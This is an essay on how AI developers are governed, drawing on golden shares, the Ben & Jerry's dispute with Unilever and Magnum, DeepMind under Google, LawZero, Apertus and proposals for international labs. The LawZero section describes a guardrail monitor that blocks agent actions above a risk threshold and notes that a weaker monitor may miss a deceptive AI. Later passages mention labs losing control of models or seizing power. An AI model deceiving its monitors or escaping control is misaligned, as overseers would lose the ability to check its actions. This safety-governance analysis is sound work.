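Smaller companies often use a veto share, sometimes called a golden share. An outside foundation holds one share that pays no dividends but lets it block a few specific changes, such as selling the company or giving the stewards a claim on profits. The foundation only has to notice a proposed change and refuse it, which doesn't require understanding the business, so the veto takes little work to maintain and is hard to weaken over time. But it can't block decisions that leave the charter unchanged, including most decisions about releasing an AI model.

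### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever and Magnum

The best-known attempt to protect a company's mission after a takeover went badly. In April 2000, Unilever agreed to buy the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million (Unilever (2000)). *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) rejects the widespread belief that company law forced the directors to accept, but describes how that belief has influenced the case for new legal forms such as the benefit corporation.

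Unilever promised by contract to keep an independent board with authority over the social mission. Its lawyer Ronald Soiefer later said of that board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The April 2000 contract, in Law Insider's *Exhibit (2)(b)*, divided power as follows.

| Subject | Who decided |
| --- | --- |
| Seats on the board of 11 | Seven independent directors, who nominated their own successors; two from an outside group; one from Unilever; the chief executive |
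| Removing an independent director | Unilever, but only if most of the independent directors asked in writing |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, ingredients, marketing and use of the trademark | A majority of the board could stop the chief executive if it reasonably found a threat to the brand's integrity |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of directors in good faith |
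| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the two sides could not agree |
| Everything else | Unilever |

The company also had to give money away every year by a formula:

$1.1 million × (producer prices now ÷ producer prices in 1999) × (sales volume now ÷ sales volume in 1999),

with the last ratio never below one. If prices had doubled and volume had tripled, the payment would be $6.6 million. The board decided how to divide the money and could give part of it to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity. After ten years, however, the payments could stop if the charity's work ceased "to be reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

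The agreement listed who could enforce which terms. Individual directors could go to court over the appointment and removal of board members. For the clauses on the social mission and the brand, it listed only the parties, which were Unilever's subsidiaries and Ben & Jerry's. Since Unilever was about to own Ben & Jerry's, it had in effect made its most important promise to a company it would control.

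For about 20 years this mattered little. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that gives only the plaintiffs' side, the board kept a Vermont factory open, resisted cheaper ingredients and banned genetically modified ones. A more expensive disagreement followed the board's decision in May 2021 that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever at first acknowledged the board's right to make such decisions, but later sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent. Ben & Jerry's sued, and its complaint pointed to the earlier acknowledgment (Ben & Jerry's, 2022). The two sides settled in December 2022. The ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank (JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's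 Israel boycott*), and Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay for charitable work, including $2 million a year for Palestinian farmers.

The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked several statements about the war in Gaza, missed payments it owed under the settlement and threatened to dismantle the board. They later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post criticising Donald Trump and pushed out a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

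In December 2025 Unilever split off its ice-cream business as Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's. Within days Magnum set new conditions for serving on the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. Three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, had to leave because of the limit. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)). The contract let Magnum remove an independent director only if the others asked. Magnum responded that it had removed nobody and had only changed who was eligible.

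An audit commissioned by Unilever found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (Alfred, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*, 2026). The charity disputes the findings and says earlier audits raised no such concerns. It lost its funding in 2025 and its offices in July 2026, then announced that it would suspend its work at the end of the year unless a court helped it (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut*, 2026).

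On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments (Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). They had warned that this reading would make the board's rights depend on Unilever policing itself. The judge followed the text, though he acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and its inability to sue.

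Ben & Jerry's has independent directors again after naming three in August, with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The plaintiffs say Magnum intends to choose all such directors from now on, which would leave the board independent in name but controlled by Magnum. Magnum has accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)), and she is suing both companies for defamation. Meanwhile, Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, put the brand's growth in 2026 at 9% and its revenue at more than $1 billion.

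Fried and Reiter, the Harvard critics of self-appointed guardians, think the independent directors had too much power. The West Bank decision supports their view, since it caused Unilever years of trouble and in the end didn't change where the ice cream was sold. But the directors also had too little power to keep their own seats. The contract gave the board wide authority over controversial subjects and almost no means of defending that authority, so an owner who disliked the board's decisions had a strong incentive to attack the board itself.

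The Danish foundation won its dispute in one meeting because it owned the votes, while Ben & Jerry's directors have spent two years in court over a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the Danish case, since the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust hold shares that elect directors, but two of Ben & Jerry's problems could still recur. First, a right to choose directors is incomplete if somebody else can decide who is eligible, so the special shares need to give control over directors' qualifications and term limits as well as their removal. Second, the contract behind OpenAI's safety committee is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit could enforce it in court against the business.

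### How far the comparison with AI holds

Foundation-owned companies mostly grew slowly, out of their own profits and with little debt, but AI developers can't wait that long. Novo Nordisk's share classes show that a foundation can keep control while outsiders supply most of the capital, and this lesson applies to AI developers too. Foundation-owned companies' good survival record may not, because low debt probably explains part of it and Anthropic, for example, has long-term commitments of roughly $900 billion. If a developer can't pay its bills, its creditors can force a sale or a reorganisation, and special voting shares give little protection against that.

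The sums at stake in the older cases were also small. The independent directors are still in court, now mainly against Magnum, over $2 million a year for farmers and $2.5 million owed to Ben & Jerry's. Anthropic's public benefit fund alone was worth about $74 billion in November 2026, so anyone who could gain from weakening such an arrangement could afford far more lawyers and a much longer legal fight. Novo Nordisk is a better guide because its weight-loss drugs made it, for a time, the most valuable company in Europe. The Novo Nordisk Foundation kept control throughout, and its *Annual Report 2025* attributes its increased giving to Novo Holdings' results. But the foundation never had a choice about selling, because its founders had settled that long before there was a fortune at stake.

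Disputes over an AI developer's mission can require much faster decisions than those at other companies. The second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit is more than two years old, and the charity expects to suspend its work before a trial. Brady reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. A court that takes two years can't settle a dispute about a six-week delay in time. An AI developer's protections therefore have to work without waiting for a court, for example through a rule that directors keep their seats and payments continue until a judge has decided, or through an arbitrator who must rule within days.

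The research offers the least evidence about harm to outsiders. Foundations seem to make companies careful about their own survival, but that does little to prevent losses that would fall mostly on other people. Novo Nordisk can't sell a drug until a regulator has approved it, so its foundation has never had to be the main safeguard against a dangerous product.

A foundation that must keep its company going could make an AI developer less safe. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has to maintain control of its two companies, which makes sense for businesses that make insulin and enzymes. But OpenAI has promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival in some circumstances. A developer that wound down its business to keep that promise would have served its mission, yet it would count as a failure in a study of corporate survival.

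## Laboratories inside larger companies, research charities and public laboratories

An AI laboratory can do without outside investors if it belongs to a highly profitable company, is funded by donations and grants, or is part of a state. It then avoids some of the pressure that investors can put on OpenAI and Anthropic, but it depends on whoever funds it.

### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson) described a stronger agreement, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed before the sale and kept secret for five years. It gave the Ethics Board control of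 any core AGI technology DeepMind created, so that Google could not take it over alone. DeepMind never published the board's membership, but one source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it.

DeepMind's work in health care gave an early sign of how far Google would respect the lab's independence. In 2016 Suleyman started a unit that handled hospital patients' records, set up an independent panel to review it, and promised that the data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Google absorbed the unit in November 2018, with three days' notice to the partner hospitals. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. One panel member had already resigned because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight, though its chairman valued the members' freedom to speak publicly. The unit was a small part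 of DeepMind, and the Ethics Board had no role in it.

Meanwhile the founders sought a firmer arrangement for the whole laboratory. After Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, they negotiated for several years for more autonomy within it. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), they feared leaving such powerful AI under one company's control. Google ended the talks in April 2021. It thought the proposal made little sense after all the money it had invested, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

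The founders had little to bargain with by then. Before the sale, DeepMind had enough cash to refuse Google's offer. In 2017 it lost £282 million, even after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. A nonprofit DeepMind would have needed somebody to cover similar losses every year, and the founders were in effect asking Google to keep funding the lab while giving up control of it. They could still threaten to leave and take loyal researchers with them, which Hodson considered one of Hassabis's main sources of power.

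### What oversight remains

The Launch Review forum, a group inside Google DeepMind, now approves the release of the laboratory's models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The AGI Futures Council, whose members are senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, is above the forum but can only make recommendations.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before the company releases a model that has reached a danger threshold, but it doesn't name that body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's three-sentence governance section thin and finds limited external accountability, although it rates the new version better overall than the last. If rivals have already made similarly capable models with few safeguards available to the public,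 the framework also lets Google conclude that its own release would add little risk.

The laboratory has also moved closer to its parent. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily work, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Three engineers told Fortune that the laboratory was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026)). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research (Nolan's *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026)).

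### Promises between a parent and its subsidiary

A subsidiary's promises hold only as long as its parent is willing to keep them. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors answer to its stockholders and are not bound by DeepMind's mission. British law requires the directors of DeepMind's British company to promote its success for the benefit of its members, which here means Alphabet, its ultimate sole owner.

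The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was weaker than it looked because the parties were Google and DeepMind, and after the sale Google could choose the people who ran DeepMind. The two companies could then agree to change the contract or ignore it. Unilever's promise about Ben & Jerry's social mission had the same problem. An independent charity with its own right to sue would have made the agreement much harder to abandon.

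Alphabet's directors could still have honoured it as good for the business in the long run, but they would have had to explain how stockholders gained from losing control of what might become the company's most valuable technology. Policies are even easier to change. Google's AI principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons until February 2025, when the company removed it without needing any outsider's agreement.

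Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google is investing. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. His remark suggests that he thought a listed company gave him less freedom to make such decisions.

### Can a rich parent afford caution?

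A parent company with large profits can pay for a delay that might ruin an independent developer. A delay costing $5 billion would take less than 4% of Alphabet's 2025 profit. OpenAI loses money, and a similar delay could drive away the investors it needs.

A rich parent also has more to lose. In the earlier example, stockholders of a $100 billion company gained on average from a release with a 99% chance of adding $20 billion and a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the laboratory belongs to a parent worth $3 trillion, and the catastrophe would bankrupt the parent too, its stockholders can expect

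0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 3,000 = −$10.2 billion.

They would want the model held back, as would the stockholders of any parent worth more than $1.98 trillion. The parent can avoid part of this loss by keeping the laboratory in a separate company, because the parent then has limited liability like any other stockholder.

The record before ChatGPT gives this argument some support. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes AI companies in those years as fairly cautious about releasing models. ChatGPT's success then threatened Google's search business, the source of its wealth, which gave Google a reason to hurry. It created a fast track for product reviews and prepared to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept. A few months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". So a rich parent company has the money to let its laboratory be cautious,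 but it may not do so when a competitor threatens its main business.

A delayed release does not by itself show that a parent company is being careful. By August 2026 Google had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and some of its staff blamed the delays partly on low morale.

### LawZero, a nonprofit without a product to sell

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He doubted that commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would keep to their missions (The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*). LawZero has no stockholders, and according to the World Economic Forum's *LawZero*, it aims for AI to be developed safely as "a global public good".

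Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. One planned use is as a guardrail for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action is harmful, and block the action if that probability is above a set threshold (SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025)). For example, if it estimated a 3% chance that deleting a company's old files would be harmful, it would block the deletion under a 1% threshold but allow it under a 5% threshold.

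LawZero began with 15 staff and about US$30 million, enough for roughly 18 months. It later won a grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia, but did not give its size (LawZero, 2026). That September, Canada and Germany promised the largest sum, C$300 million (about US$215 million). The money will help pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026).

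This is still far less than frontier companies spend. SpaceX's AI segment spent about $86 million a day on equipment in early 2026, so the two governments' entire contribution would have covered two and a half days. If LawZero spent all of it on renting chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, it could run about 12,000 of them for a year. That is enough for serious research, but not to match the largest companies' training runs.

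LawZero may be able to influence frontier developers without building rival models, as independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research do. A guardrail can be useful without being able to do everything the agent it checks can do, much as an auditor can find fraud in a business they could not run. If LawZero published a guardrail that worked well, regulators could require companies to use one like it, and a company that refused would have to explain why.

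The commercial developers would still hold most of the power. They decide whether to install the guardrail, and unless a law sets the threshold t, they can raise it when too many blocked actions annoy their customers. If an agent takes a million actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks one in a thousand, users face 1,000 needless interruptions a day. LawZero also needs access to the newest agents to test its system. And a monitor that is much weaker than the agent may miss the danger that worries Bengio most, AI that can "defeat us with deceptions that we don't anticipate".

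LawZero's board controls its mission. The board's first members include a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the historian Yuval Noah Harari (LawZero, 2026). It can stop LawZero from releasing a system but has no authority over other developers' systems. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from governments as well as markets, but two governments now provide most of its publicly known funding. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that people build AI "on Canadian terms". He could not dismiss LawZero's directors for disagreeing with him, but if LawZero expects to ask for another grant, it has a reason to avoid offending him.

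### Apertus, a public model in Switzerland

A public laboratory gives public institutions more control than a government stake in a private developer does, because they decide what it builds. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone may download, change and use commercially. They also published the training methods and documented the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages and is about 40% non-English.

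The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and it learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard approximation puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a third of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Apertus therefore shows that a small country can build a useful and unusually open model with public money, but not that it could keep up with the leading developers.

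Swiss voters control the project only indirectly. They elect a parliament, which sets the universities' budget and elects the government, and the government appoints the board that supervises both universities. The benefits go well beyond Switzerland, since a hospital in Kenya can use Apertus without paying or asking permission. To run the larger model, though, the hospital would need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, because the model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

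The universities can decide not to publish a new version, but they cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. These risks are acceptable for a model well behind the frontier. A public laboratory with a more dangerous model would have to keep it from being downloaded, and would lose the simplest way of sharing the benefits with everyone.

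### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Several countries could jointly fund work that Switzerland cannot afford alone. The usual model for such a joint project is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its 25 member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's treaty excludes work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

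The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a plan in January 2025 for a European-led laboratory to develop trustworthy AI. It estimated that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, or roughly €11 billion a year. SpaceX's AI segment spent close to that on equipment in 2025, so the laboratory could have competed with one frontier company of that year.

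CERN's rules would need changing for an AI laboratory. Physicists can publish almost everything they find, but publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons would be reckless. Giving each country one vote could also discourage the countries that pay most. With 25 members, 13 small ones could approve a release over the objections of the 12 that supplied most of the money. If a release needed two-thirds of the votes, nine members could stop it, which would suit a laboratory meant to put safety first.

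*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a much more powerful institution, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits fairly among themselves. This would remove the competition that developers give as their reason for hurrying, so the institution could wait until it had solved a safety problem. But the proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban, and countries outside the consortium would have no right to a share of the benefits.

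In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) looked instead at Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined from 1964 and voted in proportion to their investment. The United States started with 61% of the votes, and a later agreement capped any one member at 40%. An AI project with similar voting rules might attract the United States, which would be unlikely to hand its leading technology to a council where it had one vote in 25.

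The voting rule would then decide who controlled safety. With 52% of the votes, the United States could release any model alone if approval took a simple majority. If approval took two-thirds, it would need partners with about another 15% of the votes, though it could still block any release by itself. A treaty also does not fix a mission forever, as Intelsat's members showed when they turned it into a private company in 2001.

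The table sets these proposals beside the existing laboratories. The entries for the proposals describe their basic design, since none of them exists.

| Laboratory | Who can redirect its mission | Who gains | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board, and the stockholders who elect it | Alphabet's stockholders and Google's users | Its own Launch Review forum, or senior management |
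| LawZero | Its board of directors | Anyone who can use its research or guardrails | Its board, for LawZero's own systems only |
| Apertus | Two universities and the Swiss authorities above them | Anyone with suitable hardware | The universities, before publication |
| Laboratory on CERN's model | Member states, one vote each | Member states, and others if it publishes its results | The council of member states |
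| Exclusive consortium | Its member states | Its member states | The consortium, which would have no lawful rivals |
| Laboratory on Intelsat's model | Countries with the largest investments | Investing countries, in proportion to their shares | Any group with enough votes to block approval |

### Military aims and concentrated power

Governments that pay for a laboratory may want weapons or an advantage over other countries more than benefits for humanity. The treaty governing CERN, a particle physics laboratory, bans military work, but such a ban is harder to apply to AI because a model that finds faults in computer code can help a hospital repair its network or an army attack one. Member governments could let inspectors from other countries see how the laboratory uses its models, which would at least make secret military work difficult.

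Supporters of public laboratories can also point out that private ownership does not keep AI away from armies, since several leading companies already seek defence partnerships. But Anthropic, as an independent company, could refuse the Pentagon one use of its models and fight the consequences, whereas the head of a national laboratory who refused the same request would probably lose the job. An international laboratory falls between the two, because no single government could give it orders without enough votes.

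In a crisis, a government without enough votes could still send soldiers to a data centre on its territory and take the models, whatever the treaty said. The members could make this harder by splitting the key to the stored models so that, for example, five of seven countries had to cooperate to unlock them. That would not protect a model that was already running. They could also place the data centres in several countries, so that no country controlled all the computing power.

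Concentration of power is a stronger objection to the exclusive consortium than to the other proposals. If its leaders misjudged a danger or tried to use the technology to dominate everyone else, no other laboratory could expose the mistake or resist them. Its defenders reply that voting among many countries would spread power more widely than today, when a few executives and founders control the leading companies. This reply is fair if the members disagree with one another and can see what the laboratory is doing, but much weaker if they are close allies of one dominant country.

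Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, preferred a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries, partly so that if one failed or seized power, others could oppose it. But more laboratories mean more chances of an accident. If each of five laboratories had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A network is therefore easier to justify for research on guardrails and testing, where one laboratory's error does limited harm, than for training the most dangerous models.
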